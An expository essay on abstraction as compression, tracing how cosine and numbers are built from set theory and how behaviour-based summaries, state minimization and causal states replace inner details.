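# Abstraction as compression: replacing a thing's inner workings with its input-output behaviour in mathematics and science

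## The idea: keep what a thing does, drop how it is made

To find the horizontal pull of a taut cable, an engineer multiplies the tension by the cosine of the cable's angle to the ground. At 60 degrees the cosine is one half, so a cable under 800 newtons of tension pulls horizontally with 400 newtons. The engineer doesn't need to know how mathematicians define cosine to get the right answer.

Abstraction, in general, means replacing a detailed description of a thing with a shorter one that still answers some questions about it. The detailed one, the *low-level description*, gives a full account of the thing in terms of its parts or its definition. The shorter one, the *high-level summary*, is what a person keeps for use after setting the full account aside. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists all study abstraction, but they do not all mean the same thing by the word. The idea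 here is that a reasoner with limited memory replaces a complicated structure with a short account of its outward behaviour, then builds on that account as though the thing were simple. If this is right, it helps explain how people who can keep only a little in mind can do mathematics.

### Functions, axioms and interfaces

A function returns exactly one output for each input. Doubling, for example, returns 6 for 3 and 10 for 5. The function's *input-output mapping* is the whole pairing of inputs with outputs, and it doesn't specify how to compute the output. A person can double a number by adding it to itself or by multiplying it by two, and both procedures have the same mapping.

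A definition gives the meaning of a word or symbol in terms of others, which have definitions too. This chain has to stop somewhere, and in mathematics it stops at a few undefined notions. *Axioms*, statements that a theory accepts without proof, specify how those notions behave. The usual axioms today are ZFC (Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice). They concern sets, which are collections, and the only undefined relation is membership in a set. Ernst Zermelo published the first list in 1908, and Abraham Fraenkel revised it in 1922. *Layer 1 — Set Theory*, an online outline of mathematics, describes numbers as sets and functions as sets of ordered pairs, each containing an input and its output. Cosine is therefore a set, but people doing trigonometry don't treat it as one.

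People replace a thing's inner workings with an *interface*, a list of the properties through which they may handle it. Philip Engel, in an essay for the *Hypocrite Reader*, approaches the integers this way. He starts from facts such as a + b = b + a and ab = ba, notes that these are not enough to characterise the integers, and adds others about special elements such as 0 and 1. The finished list is meant to characterise the integers, so that nobody proving a theorem has to settle what the number 3 is made of.

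Cosine has an interface as well. Its value at 0 is 1, it repeats every 360 degrees, and it obeys the rule cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Someone who knows the sines and cosines of 30 and 45 degrees can use this rule to find the cosine of 75 degrees without using any sets: cos 75° = cos 45° cos 30° − sin 45° sin 30° = (√6 − √2)/4, or about 0.259.

### Ruthenis's account

In *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*, Thane Ruthenis, a researcher in agent foundations (the theory of what goal-directed reasoners are and how they model the world), ties abstraction to memory. Ruthenis considers a reasoner who starts with a fixed stock of concepts, called "mental primitives", and can define new concepts only by combining old ones. The stock is functionally complete if combinations of its members can define any mathematical object. The term comes from logic, as does one of Ruthenis's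 examples, the NAND gate, a circuit element that returns 0 when both of its inputs are 1 and returns 1 otherwise. Enough NAND gates can be combined into a circuit for any function of finitely many zeros and ones.

A textbook circuit for adding two 32-digit binary numbers takes nearly three hundred NAND gates, and Ruthenis points out that for any fixed set of primitives, some pattern will take millions. This would not matter with unlimited working memory, but a bounded reasoner needs a further trick, which Ruthenis describes in four steps: take the low-level definition of the composite object, remove all its internal complexity, attach a high-level external summary, and store the result. For the adding circuit, the definition is the wiring diagram. The reasoner replaces it with "returns the sum of its two inputs" and stores that summary under the name *adder*. Someone designing a multiplication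 circuit can then draw boxes marked "adder" without thinking about gates.

The trick involves two kinds of memory. Long-term storage holds what a reasoner knows but is not currently thinking about, such as the multiplication table or a friend's address. Working memory holds the few items in use. Ruthenis treats them as separate limits. Long-term storage has to keep a growing stock of summaries within reach, and working memory has to hold several of them at once while the reasoner plans or calculates. The four steps free room in working memory, but every new summary takes up space in long-term storage, a tradeoff Ruthenis does not spell out.

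The cosine example comes from a companion post, *Agency As a Natural Abstraction*. Suppose someone builds all of mathematics up from ZFC. The objects that the axioms describe combine into larger and larger structures, until working on the structures directly takes too much memory. Ruthenis observes that we think of cosine as an object with its own properties rather than in terms of the axioms, and that we summarize its inner workings as an input-output mapping. Trigonometry is then a layer of such summaries. Ruthenis counts calculus, probability theory, statistics and topology as further layers, and holds that every new theorem or reusable function adds, in a sense, another abstract object.

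Ruthenis heads the *Gears-Level* post with the warning "Highly speculative, much of this is probably wrong" and calls the companion post a "speculative attempt". In both posts, Ruthenis uses the account of abstraction as one step in a larger argument about how goal-directed AI systems could emerge from training, and the strongest disclaimers apply to that argument. Ruthenis counts the built-in primitives and the imperfect summarising among the parts that feel relatively plausible. Still, the case for the memory claim rests on introspection and analogy, and neither post includes measurements of what a mathematician holds in mind when using cosine.

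The history of cosine also runs in the opposite direction from the four steps. According to Wolfram Research's *Introduction to the Cosine Function*, Edmund Gunter introduced the word "cosinus" and Isaac Newton found the function's series expansion, both in the seventeenth century. Mathematicians therefore had a usable summary of cosine more than two hundred years before anyone could write its definition in ZFC, so they cannot have reached the summary by removing details from that definition. The four steps are wrong as a history of cosine, but they may still describe its use, since a person who calculates today works from the summary.

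Ruthenis expects real minds to carry out the four steps badly. A summary may keep traces of the concepts that went into it, as when a metaphor brings along assumptions that nobody meant to make, and Ruthenis calls such summaries "leaky". (Programmers more often use the word for the reverse fault, in which the summary omits some part of the interior that turns out to change the answer.)

In a later post, *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* (September 2025), Ruthenis sets the stricter task of finding the most compact way to represent a set of variables *without* losing information. The procedure moves information that several variables share into a new variable and leaves each original with only the information unique to it. In a toy shop's catalogue, the facts common to all toys would appear once, and each product's entry would hold only its own details. Anyone could reconstruct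 the full entries from these parts, but after the four steps, reconstruction is impossible unless somebody has kept the wiring diagram. Ruthenis's work therefore includes two kinds of compression, one that removes repetition and one that discards information.

### Four premises

Ruthenis does not lay the argument out formally. It comes apart into four claims:

1. A limited reasoner cannot hold full low-level descriptions in mind while reasoning.
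2. Most uses of a thing depend only on its outside behaviour.
3. That behaviour has a short description.
4. The short description can serve as a part in further constructions.

If all four claims are true, a reasoner can work with structures far too large to hold in memory all at once, and can repeat the swap whenever a new structure becomes unwieldy. Each claim depends on different conditions.

In *Agency As a Natural Abstraction*, Ruthenis supports premise 1 with the general argument that a reasoner who is part of the world is smaller than the world, and so cannot store its complete state. This is persuasive for the physical world but gives little support to the premise in mathematics. A definition of cosine from sets is long, but it is not larger than a brain, and a patient person could write it out. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis grants that pen and paper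 may let people model systems too complex to fit in their heads. The premise therefore has to be about how much someone can hold in mind *at one time*, even with the definition written down in front of them. Supporting this empirical claim requires measuring the capacity of working memory and the length of the definitions that mathematicians would otherwise have to hold in mind.

The claim that outside behaviour is enough seems safest for mathematical functions. In set theory a function is its set of input-output pairs, so two formulas that give the same pairs over the real numbers define the same function, and no fact about the function itself can depend on which formula somebody chose. With computer programs, the inner workings can still matter when the outputs match. Two programs may return the same sorted list, one in a second and the other in an hour, and that difference matters a great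 deal to a user in a hurry. So whether behaviour is enough depends on what someone wants to know.

In *What is Abstraction?*, John Wentworth, whose work on abstraction Ruthenis draws on, starts from a detailed model and a set of queries, and defines abstraction as keeping exactly the information that bears on those queries. He also notes that if the queries are whatever the summary happens to answer, anything counts as a summary of anything. Premise 2 has content only if someone fixes the list of uses beforehand, and justifying the word "most" requires counting how often people need to go back to the inner workings.

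Premise 3 is a substantive claim, because reducing a thing to its input-output mapping doesn't always make it smaller. For cosine, the mapping is an infinite table. A person can only remember a short rule that generates the table, and not every mapping has one. Consider functions that take ten binary digits and return one. There are 1,024 possible inputs, so each function's full table takes 1,024 binary digits, and there are 2^1024 different tables. There are fewer than 2^1000 binary descriptions shorter than 1,000 digits, so fewer than one table in sixteen million has a description at least 25 digits shorter than the table itself.

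Almost every function, then, is incompressible, and the premise amounts to saying that the functions people care about are rare exceptions. For example, nLab, a collaborative mathematics wiki, gives a single axiom on its *cosine* page that replaces an infinite table of values. It defines cos(x) as the unique number that the sums 1 − x²/2! + x⁴/4! − … approach as they grow longer. Mathematics may be full of such functions because the world is orderly, or because mathematicians only bother to name the functions they can describe briefly. The premise would be true either way, but in the second case it would be a fact about which functions mathematicians choose to name.

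Ruthenis, in *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* (2024), asks that a set of high-level concepts be compact, accurate and comprehensive, meaning that the same few concepts work across the whole domain. A counterexample is phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought burning materials released. To fit the measurements, it needed positive mass in some materials and negative mass in metals, which gain weight when they burn. A theory that needs a separate correction for each case is no longer short once the corrections are included. A commenter on Wentworth's post asked what would happen if someone discarded the irrelevant information and then encrypted the rest. The result could be short and complete but useless to anyone without enormous computing power. Wentworth replied that the posts had ignored limits on computation. For a reasoner with such limits, the short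 description also has to be easy to use.

The exactness of mathematics matters for the remaining step, building on the summary. Wentworth distinguishes abstraction in algebra and programming, where everything is exact, from most abstraction about the physical world, which involves probabilities. A physical NAND gate treats both 0.01 volts and 0.02 volts as zero, and electrical noise occasionally makes it return the wrong output. An exact summary can support a thousand further layers with no loss of accuracy. But if each layer is right 99.9 per cent of the time, errors occur independently, and any one error spoils the result, a thousand layers give the right answer only about 37 per cent of the time. For premise 4 to hold outside mathematics, errors have to stay small or cancel out.

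Even a summary that works well takes effort to learn. Ruthenis stresses in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* that a summary does not behave like the parts it summarises. A ball follows different rules from its particles, and a long run of chess moves becomes a strategy, which players discuss in terms that don't apply to any single move. Anyone who adopts the summary has to learn its rules, so learning them must take less effort than working with the old description.

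The natural abstraction hypothesis, which Ruthenis takes from Wentworth, is the separate and stronger claim that a wide range of reasoners will arrive at roughly the same high-level summaries. It could be false even if all four premises are true, because two reasoners might each save memory using quite different summaries.

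## The cosine function, built up from sets

Ruthenis's example assumes that cosine has a full description in terms of sets and that nobody could think using that description. The description exists, and most of it concerns numbers, since defining cosine takes only a line once the real numbers are available.

### From the empty set to the real numbers

The ZFC axioms guarantee an empty set, written ∅. They also guarantee that for any two sets a and b there is a set {a, b} containing only a and b, and that any set of sets has a union containing all their members. vEnhance, a mathematics blogger who went through these axioms in 2014, compares the project to writing "machine code" for mathematics.

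The natural numbers come first. In John von Neumann's version, 0 is ∅ and every later number is the set of the smaller ones, so 1 is {0}, 2 is {0, 1} and 3 is {0, 1, 2}. Without the names, 3 is {∅, {∅}, {∅, {∅}}}. A further axiom guarantees a set containing all these numbers. Two rules define addition: a + 0 = a, and a plus the successor of n is the successor of a + n.

The set {a, b} is the same set as {b, a}, so it can't record which member comes first. Kazimierz Kuratowski therefore defined the ordered pair (a, b) as the set {{a}, {a, b}}. Then (0, 1) is {{0}, {0, 1}} and (1, 0) is {{1}, {0, 1}}, which is a different set.

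Negative numbers can be built from ordered pairs of natural numbers. The pair (2, 5) can stand for 2 − 5, but (0, 3) and (1, 4) have the same difference, so mathematicians define the integer −3 as the set of all such pairs. Two pairs (a, b) and (c, d) belong to the same integer when a + d = b + c, a test that uses only addition of natural numbers. Fractions work the same way, with division in place of subtraction. Two-thirds is the set of all pairs of integers (p, q), with q not zero, for which 3p = 2q.

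The rational numbers, or fractions, leave gaps. For example, no fraction squares to 2. In 1872 Richard Dedekind filled the gaps by defining each real number as a set of rationals, now called a Dedekind cut (other constructions also work). UCLA's *MATH 131AH notes* (2023) define a cut as a set that contains some rationals but not all of them, has no largest member, and, for each rational it contains, also contains every smaller one. The square root of 2 is the cut containing every rational that is negative or has a square less than 2.

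A real number is an infinite set of rationals, each rational is an infinite set of pairs of integers, and each integer is an infinite set of pairs of natural numbers. The real number 1 is the set of all rationals below 1, which is a different set from the natural number 1, {∅}. People doing arithmetic don't normally need to keep track of which 1 they are using.

### The definition of cosine

Since functions are sets of ordered pairs, the construction now supplies them too. An infinite sequence is a function whose inputs are the natural numbers. It has the limit L if, for every positive number ε, however small, all its terms from some point on lie within ε of L. For each real number x, cos x is the limit of the sums in

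cos x = Σ (−1)ⁿ x²ⁿ/(2n)! = 1 − x²/2! + x⁴/4! − x⁶/6! + …

Here 4! means 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and x is an angle in radians, where π radians equal 180 degrees. Cosine is the set of all pairs (x, cos x).

The factorials eventually outgrow the powers of x, so the terms shrink quickly enough for the sums to converge for every x. The reals are needed to guarantee that the sums have a limit. At x = 1, every sum is rational but cos 1 is irrational, so the sums would have no limit if the construction had stopped at fractions.

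### How Metamath and Lean define it

Two online libraries contain the whole chain in a form a computer can check. One belongs to Metamath, a project whose contributors write out proofs in full detail from the axioms. Metamath Proof Explorer's *Real and Complex Numbers* describes a construction that starts with the positive rationals and positive reals, then adds negative numbers, and ends with the complex numbers, which have the form a + bi with i² = −1. It takes 36 temporary definitions and 254 theorems, and covers the same material as Edmund Landau's 136-page textbook *Foundations of Analysis*.

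Among the 254 theorems are 22 laws of arithmetic, such as x · y = y · x and the law that every non-empty set of real numbers with an upper bound has a least upper bound. After proving these laws, the contributors list them again as axioms, and later proofs cite the axioms without going back to the construction. If someone replaced the Dedekind cuts with another construction that satisfied the same 22 laws, no later proof would have to change. Here people have carried out Ruthenis's four steps, though on the number system rather than on cosine. The same page quotes Landau's complaint that his daughters thought they had learned calculus at school but still didn't know why x · y = y · x, though they had completed several semesters of chemistry without knowing this.

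Metamath defines the cosine of x as (exp(ix) + exp(−ix))/2, where exp x is the series 1 + x + x²/2! + x³/3! + …. Intuitionistic Logic Explorer's *Definition df-ef* (2005), from a sister library, defines exp by the same series. One of the first facts about cosine, Metamath Proof Explorer's *Theorem cosf* (2007), is only that it turns complex numbers into complex numbers. The proof has 14 steps. Traced back through earlier theorems, it depends on 45 axioms and rules of logic, including laws about numbers, and on about 130 definitions.

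Mathlib, the main library for the proof checker Lean, builds cosine in a similar way but starts from a different construction of the real numbers, which LeanSearch shows as classes of sequences of rationals. Mathlib's *Exponential, trigonometric and hyperbolic trigonometric functions* again defines the exponential by its series. *Trigonometric and hyperbolic trigonometric functions* defines the complex cosine from the exponential, and the real cosine as the real part of the complex cosine. In Mathlib, the cosine series is a theorem, which *Trigonometric functions as sums of infinite series* proves. Mathlib also marks cosine "noncomputable", meaning that Lean does not turn the definition into a program for calculating values.

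Ruthenis's instruction to take "the" low-level definition needs some care, because cosine has several. Strictly speaking, they define different objects, since they use different constructions of the real numbers and Metamath's version also accepts complex inputs. But they all give the same value for every real input.

### How long is the full description?

People shorten the chain by using names such as "integer" and "limit". Mathias (1999), in *The ineffable name of 1*, worked out how long a definition becomes without such names for a much simpler object, the number 1 as Nicolas Bourbaki defined it. Bourbaki is the pen name of a group of mostly French mathematicians who set out in the 1930s to rebuild mathematics from set theory. They suggested that their definition of 1 would take tens of thousands of symbols. The title of Mathias (2002), *A term of length 4 523 659 424 929*, gives the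 true figure, which excludes another 1,179,618,517,981 links showing which symbols belong together. Printed at 4 million symbols to a book, the definition would fill more than a million books.

The explosion in length comes from Bourbaki's treatment of "there exists". Most logicians take either "there exists" or "for all" as a basic symbol. Bourbaki starts instead from an operator τ (tau), where τₓ(R) names some object that satisfies the condition R, if there is one. "There exists an x such that R" then means that R is true of τₓ(R). Writing this out requires replacing every x in R with a copy of τₓ(R), and each copy contains R again.

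Mathias gives the example of a condition 50 symbols long that contains x twice and y five times. Putting "there exists a y" in front replaces each y with a 51-symbol expression, which brings the length to 300. The longer formula contains x twelve times, so putting "there exists an x" in front of it replaces each x with a 301-symbol expression, and the length reaches 3,900. Adding the two quantifiers in the opposite order gives an equivalent statement only 2,400 symbols long.

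Small choices of definition change the total enormously. Bourbaki's first edition treats the ordered pair as a basic notion, while the 1970 edition defines it as Kuratowski did. Solovay (1998), in *Results*, calculated by computer that this change raises the length of the definition of 1 to about 2.4 × 10⁵⁴ symbols (Mathias had estimated 2 × 10⁷³). Mathias also found a 176-symbol definition in Bourbaki's system, which defines 1 as some set Z with a member that equals every member of Z.

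Unlike ZFC, Bourbaki's system has an operator τ, which a contributor to nForum, a discussion site for nLab, describes as a "global choice operator". With "for all" as a basic symbol, we can state that x is the number 1 in fourteen symbols: ∀y(y ∈ x ↔ ∀z ¬z ∈ y). This means that the members of x are exactly the sets that have no members. The trillions of symbols are therefore due more to Bourbaki's notation than to the number 1 itself.

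Metamath gives the length of its ZFC proof of 2 + 2 = 4 as 26,323 steps if each theorem, once proved, can be reused in new cases, and about 7.4 × 10²⁸ steps if not. When Anarcocap-socdem (2024) recounted the steps in *Trying to understand 2p2e4*, the figures had fallen to 12,178 and about 5.9 × 10¹². Mario Carneiro, a Metamath contributor, replied that one major change that had greatly reduced such numbers was separating the real numbers from their construction. The newer proof starts from the laws of arithmetic and doesn't use the Dedekind cuts.

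None of these figures is a length for cosine, and the ZFC figure might turn out to be fairly small. Friedman (2020), in *Foundational Challenge*, notes that ZFC has no provision for abbreviations but thinks that the resulting blow-ups "might not be so bad in real world cases". The exact length hardly matters for Ruthenis's purposes, because a chain of more than a hundred definitions is surely too much to keep in mind at once, even with the names left in.

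### Rival definitions, and why they agree

School textbooks usually start with a circle of radius 1 around the point (0, 0) rather than with a series. Someone who starts at (1, 0) and walks anticlockwise along the circle for a distance x ends up at a point with horizontal coordinate cos x and height sin x.

In physics, cosine often appears as the solution to an equation about rates of change. If f′ is the rate at which f changes, and f″ is the rate at which f′ changes, then cosine is the function with f″ = −f, f(0) = 1 and f′(0) = 0. In suitable units, it gives the position of a weight on a spring after someone pulls the weight out to 1 and lets go.

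A convenient way to show that the definitions agree is to check that each satisfies f″ = −f, with value 1 and rate of change 0 at x = 0. For the series, we use the fact that xᵏ changes at the rate kxᵏ⁻¹. Differentiating x⁴/4! therefore gives x³/3!, and differentiating again gives x²/2!. Differentiating every term twice turns 1 − x²/2! + x⁴/4! − … into −1 + x²/2! − x⁴/4! + …, which is the original series with its signs reversed. At x = 0 the series equals 1 and its rate of change is 0, as required.

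A walker moves counterclockwise around the circle at speed 1. The walker always moves at right angles to the radius, so the velocity at the point (c, s) is (−s, c). Hence c′ = −s and s′ = c, so c″ = −s′ = −c. The walk starts at (1, 0), so c starts at 1 and c′ at 0.

The cosine series also follows from the complex exponential. In exp(ix) + exp(−ix), the odd powers of x cancel and the even powers double. The powers of i cycle through 1, i, −1, −i, so the remaining terms alternate in sign, and half the sum is the series for cosine.

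The remaining step is to show that the equation has only one solution with these starting values. Suppose f and g are both solutions, and let h = f − g. Then h″ = −h, and both h and h′ start at 0. The quantity h² + h′² changes at the rate 2hh′ + 2h′h″, which is 2hh′ − 2h′h, or 0. Since the quantity starts at 0 and never changes, h is always 0, so f and g are the same function.

Each definition makes different facts easy to see. The circle definition makes it clear that cosine repeats every 2π and never goes above 1, which is hard to see from the series. The series gives a way to calculate cosine to as many decimal places as anyone wants.

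### One law that nearly determines cosine

These definitions all obtain cosine from something else: powers, a circle, a spring, the exponential. An equation named after Jean le Rond d'Alembert mentions only how the function's own values are related:

f(x + y) + f(x − y) = 2 f(x) f(y)

Cosine obeys it because the rules for cos(x + y) and cos(x − y) differ only in the sign of the sine term, which cancels when the two are added. Very few other functions do. Setting y = 0 gives 2f(x) = 2f(x)f(0), so f(0) = 1 unless f is zero everywhere. As *Martingale Transformations of Brownian Motion with Application to Functional Equations* (2021) points out, setting x = 0 then gives f(−y) = f(y), so f′(0) = 0 if f has a rate of change there.

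For a smooth function, taking the rate of change twice with respect to y and then setting y = 0 gives f″(x) = f″(0) f(x), which is the spring equation with the constant f″(0) in place of −1. If the constant is negative, f(x) is cos ax for some positive number a. If it is zero, f(x) is 1 everywhere. If it is positive, f(x) is cosh ax, where cosh x = (exp x + exp(−x))/2, a curve with the shape of a hanging chain. *d'Alembert's Functional Equation and a Globally Convex Free-Action Principle on Positive Paths* (2026) gives the same list of solutions and cites a theorem of János Aczél that every continuous solution is smooth.

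Continuity matters here. In a 2015 post, vEnhance discusses discontinuous functions g that satisfy g(x + y) = g(x) + g(y), and links them to the axiom of choice. For any such g, cos(g(x)) also satisfies d'Alembert's equation.

Cosine is the only continuous solution whose first positive zero is at π/2. The constant function 1 and cosh ax are never zero, and the function that is zero everywhere has no first positive zero. According to Mathlib's *Complex trigonometric functions*, the zeros of cosine are the odd multiples of π/2, so the first positive zero of cos ax is at π/(2a), which equals π/2 only when a is 1. The choice of π/2 only sets the unit of angle, so if the first zero is at 90 instead, the same law gives the cosine of an angle in degrees.

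### Calculating cos 75°

The addition formula has already given cos 75° as (√6 − √2)/4, or about 0.2588, from the sines and cosines of 45° and 30°. The series needs no known sines or cosines but takes more arithmetic. In radians, 75° is 5π/12, or about 1.308997.

| Term | Value | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0000000 | 1.0000000 |
| −x²/2! | −0.8567365 | 0.1432635 |
| x⁴/4! | 0.1223329 | 0.2655964 |
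| −x⁶/6! | −0.0069871 | 0.2586093 |
| x⁸/8! | 0.0002138 | 0.2588231 |
| −x¹⁰/10! | −0.0000041 | 0.2588190 |

Six terms match (√6 − √2)/4 to seven decimal places. Because the signs alternate and the terms shrink, the error is smaller than the next term, which is about 0.00000005.

D'Alembert's equation also gives the answer, without series or sines. With angles in degrees, f(0) = 1 and the first positive zero is at 90, so f is positive between them. Taking x = y = 45 gives f(90) + f(0) = 2f(45)², so f(45) = √2/2. Taking x = 60 and y = 30 gives f(90) + f(30) = 2f(60)f(30), so f(60) = 1/2. Then x = y = 30 gives f(30) = √3/2, and x = y = 15 gives f(15) ≈ 0.965926. Taking x = 45 and y = 30 gives f(75) + f(15) = 2f(45)f(30) = √6/2 ≈ 1.224745, and subtracting f(15) gives f(75) ≈ 0.258819. Repeatedly halving and adding angles gets arbitrarily close to every other angle, and continuity fixes the remaining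 values.

Ruthenis describes the summary of cosine as an input-output mapping, but people find it more useful to remember a few laws. A table in steps of one degree has no entry for 75.5°, and even a perfect table would not make the relations between entries obvious. One such relation, d'Alembert's equation, turns a sum of two cosines into a product. If two musical notes sound together at 440 and 442 vibrations per second, the product describes a single note at 441 vibrations per second that swells and fades twice every second. Piano tuners listen for this beating.

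### A leak in computer arithmetic

Mathlib includes the law cos 2x = 1 − 2 sin² x, so 1 − cos x and 2 sin²(x/2) are the same function. But computers usually do decimal calculations in a format called double precision. In that format, at x = 10⁻⁸, 1 − cos x returns exactly 0, while 2 sin²(x/2) returns about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is correct.

Double precision keeps 53 significant binary digits, so the largest number it can store below 1 is 1 − 2⁻⁵³, or roughly 1 − 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. The true value of cos(10⁻⁸) is about 1 − 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. That is slightly closer to 1 than to the next number down, so the computer rounds it to 1, and subtracting it from 1 gives 0. The rounding error, though tiny compared with 1, is as large as the correct answer. The other expression avoids numbers close to 1. The sine of 5 × 10⁻⁹ is almost exactly 5 × 10⁻⁹ and its square is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, and the computer stores numbers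 this small with as many significant digits as larger ones.

An angle of 10⁻⁸ radians at the Earth's centre spans about six centimetres on the surface. A mapping program that worked out distances from 1 − cos x would calculate a distance of zero between two points that far apart.

The cosine routine correctly returned the closest number available. The two expressions define the same function but compute it by different procedures, so a programmer who knows only the function has no reason to prefer either. The programmer can derive the safer expression from the laws of cosine, but has to know how the machine stores numbers near 1 to see why it is safer.

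## Abbreviations, black boxes and lossy summaries

People use the word "abstraction" for three operations, which are easiest to tell apart by asking which questions a person can still answer afterwards. For example, 1 − cos x and 2 sin²(x/2) define the same function, so the difference between them doesn't matter to someone who only wants the function's true values, but it does matter to someone who wants to know what a computer will print.

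Whether a shorter description is an abbreviation, a black box or a lossy summary, it is enough to answer a question if the answer is the same for everything that fits the description. For example, a teacher who writes down only that 28 pupils came on the trip can work out whether the coach has enough seats, since any group of 28 needs the same number. The teacher can't work out whether Anna came, because some groups of 28 include her and others don't.

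An *abbreviation* is a name for a longer expression, together with a record of what the name stands for. For example, mathematicians write 7! for 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and anyone with the record can write the product out again. Because the record identifies exactly one expression, abbreviating loses no information about that expression, including its length.

A *black box* keeps a thing's whole input-output mapping and drops its construction. Two constructions with the same mapping become the same black box, so the black box can be used to answer only those questions that have the same answer for every construction with that mapping. A *lossy summary* keeps less than the mapping, so at least two different mappings fit it.

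The adding circuit from Ruthenis's account can go through all three:

| What someone keeps | How many gates does it have? | What is 13 + 9? | Is 13 + 9 odd? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbreviation: the name "adder" and the wiring diagram it stands for | Answerable | Answerable | Answerable |
| Black box: the output for every pair of inputs | Not answerable | Answerable | Answerable |
| Lossy summary: the output is odd when exactly one input is odd | Not answerable | Not answerable | Answerable |

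Ruthenis's four steps store a name but discard the wiring diagram, so they produce a black box at best and may well produce only a lossy summary. For example, the sum of two 32-digit binary numbers can have 33 digits, and a circuit with only 32 output wires drops the extra digit, so the summary "returns the sum of its two inputs" is wrong for large inputs.

Millidge (2021), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, proposes a way to measure how badly a lossy summary leaks. Each question is answered from the summary, assuming as little as possible about what it leaves out, and the answer is compared with the truth. If someone tosses a coin ten times and records only that it landed heads seven times, there are 120 possible orders. Assuming as little as possible means treating them as equally likely, which gives the first toss a 70 per cent chance of being heads. If it was heads, the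 usual measure of the gap is log₂(1/0.7), or about half a bit of missing information. The gap is zero for the number of heads, because the summary records it.

Millidge averages the gap over all the questions, weighted by how often each comes up, so the same summary can be excellent for one user and poor for another. Someone who wants to estimate how biased the coin is needs only the number of heads. If the chance of heads is p, every sequence of ten flips with seven heads has the same probability, p⁷(1 − p)³, so the order carries no information about p. Statisticians call such a summary a *sufficient statistic*.

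### When do two states behave the same?

Two functions have the same behaviour if they give the same output for each input. Many things also have a memory. A ticket machine's response to a coin depends on what the customer has already put in, so comparing two machines requires comparing their responses to whole sequences of coins.

The simplest model of such a thing is a *finite-state machine*, which is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them as it reads symbols. Consider a machine that reads a binary number from left to right and has to tell whether the number is divisible by 3. Writing a 0 after a binary number doubles it, and writing a 1 doubles it and adds 1. Suppose the designer, being cautious, makes the machine track the remainder on division by 6:

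| Remainder so far | After reading 0 | After reading 1 | Divisible by 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | No |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | No |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | No |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | No |

The number 21 is 10101 in binary. The machine starts at 0 and passes through 1, 2, 5 and 4 to reach 3, so the answer is yes.

The job needs fewer than six states. We can find the surplus by grouping the states by their answers, which gives {0, 3} and {1, 2, 4, 5}, and then checking whether any next digit separates states within a group. Reading a 1 takes states 1 and 4 to state 3, where the answer is yes, but takes 2 and 5 to state 5, where it is no. The larger group therefore splits into {1, 4} and {2, 5}. There are no further splits, because the two states in each group have identical rows. Merging each group into a single state leaves three states, which correspond to the remainders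 on division by 3.

In 1957, John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved a theorem that gives the fewest states a finite-state machine needs for a yes-or-no task on strings of symbols. Two strings are equivalent if adding the same ending to both always gives the same answer for both. A finite-state machine can do the task exactly when there are finitely many classes of equivalent strings. The smallest such machine has one state for each class, and it is unique apart from the names of its states.

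For divisibility by 3, binary numbers fall into three classes, one for each remainder. Multiples of 3 differ from other numbers before any digits are appended. Appending a 1 separates numbers with remainder 1 from those with remainder 2, since 2 × 1 + 1 is divisible by 3 and 2 × 2 + 1 is not. Two numbers with the same remainder still have matching remainders after the same digits are appended to both.

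In the theorem, two internal states have the "same behaviour" if no future input can reveal a difference between them to an outside observer. Whether they do depends on what is being tested. States 0 and 3 behave alike in a test for divisibility by 3 but not in a test for divisibility by 6. The test for 6 needs only four states, because states 1 and 4 have identical rows and both mean no, and the same is true of 2 and 5. All six states are needed only if the machine has to give the remainder itself.

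The number of states in a machine is different from the length of its description. The smallest machine that tests divisibility by 1,000,003 has 1,000,003 states, yet its rule fits on one line, and storing the current state takes only 20 binary digits. A test for whether a string contains equally many zeros and ones also has a short rule, but no finite-state machine can perform it, because the machine would need a separate state for each possible number of opening zeros, and that number has no limit. A reasoner has to store both the rule and, while using it, the current state, and either can be small while the other is large.

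### Adding chance

Two histories of a random process can count as equivalent if they give the same probabilities for everything that might happen next. *Computational Mechanics* calls these classes of equivalent histories *causal states*. Suppose a woman never eats out two days running, and on any other day tosses a fair coin to decide. Once we know whether she ate out yesterday, the rest of her history doesn't improve predictions of when she will eat out, so the process has two causal states.

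A process's *statistical complexity* is the average information needed to record its current causal state. If the states occur with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. In the long run the woman eats out on a third of all days, which gives about 0.92 bits. If she tossed the coin every day, there would be only one causal state and the complexity would be zero.

*Computational Mechanics* proves that causal states predict as well as the full history, that no equally predictive set of states has lower complexity, and that any such set with the same complexity is the same set under new names (apart from histories with zero probability). The main step is to show that each state in an equally predictive rival set lies inside a single causal state. A rival state cannot combine histories from two causal states, because that would blend two different forecasts into one vaguer forecast.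 Anyone who knows the rival state therefore also knows the causal state, so the causal state cannot contain more information.

In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) extend the theory to systems that also take inputs. They want to find more efficient simulated environments for testing AI agents, but the theory applies to any system. They define an agent's interface as the probability of every sequence of outcomes given every sequence of actions, which amounts to a probabilistic input-output mapping. A model of the system has hidden states that generate these probabilities, and one interface can have many models.

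As with the divisibility machine, merging states that behave alike shrinks a model without changing its interface. When chance is involved, however, merging may leave redundant states. One state might behave exactly like an even mixture of two others, which makes it redundant, but merging leaves it in place because it matches neither of them. Rosas and colleagues note that allowing negative "probabilities" always makes it possible to reach the smallest number of states, but nobody can run a simulation in which a state occurs with probability −0.1. The problem doesn't arise for *predictive* models, whose states contain no information about the future beyond what past inputs and outputs provide. They prove that merging the states of any predictive model of a given interface leads to the same smallest predictive model, whose states are the causal states for a system with inputs.

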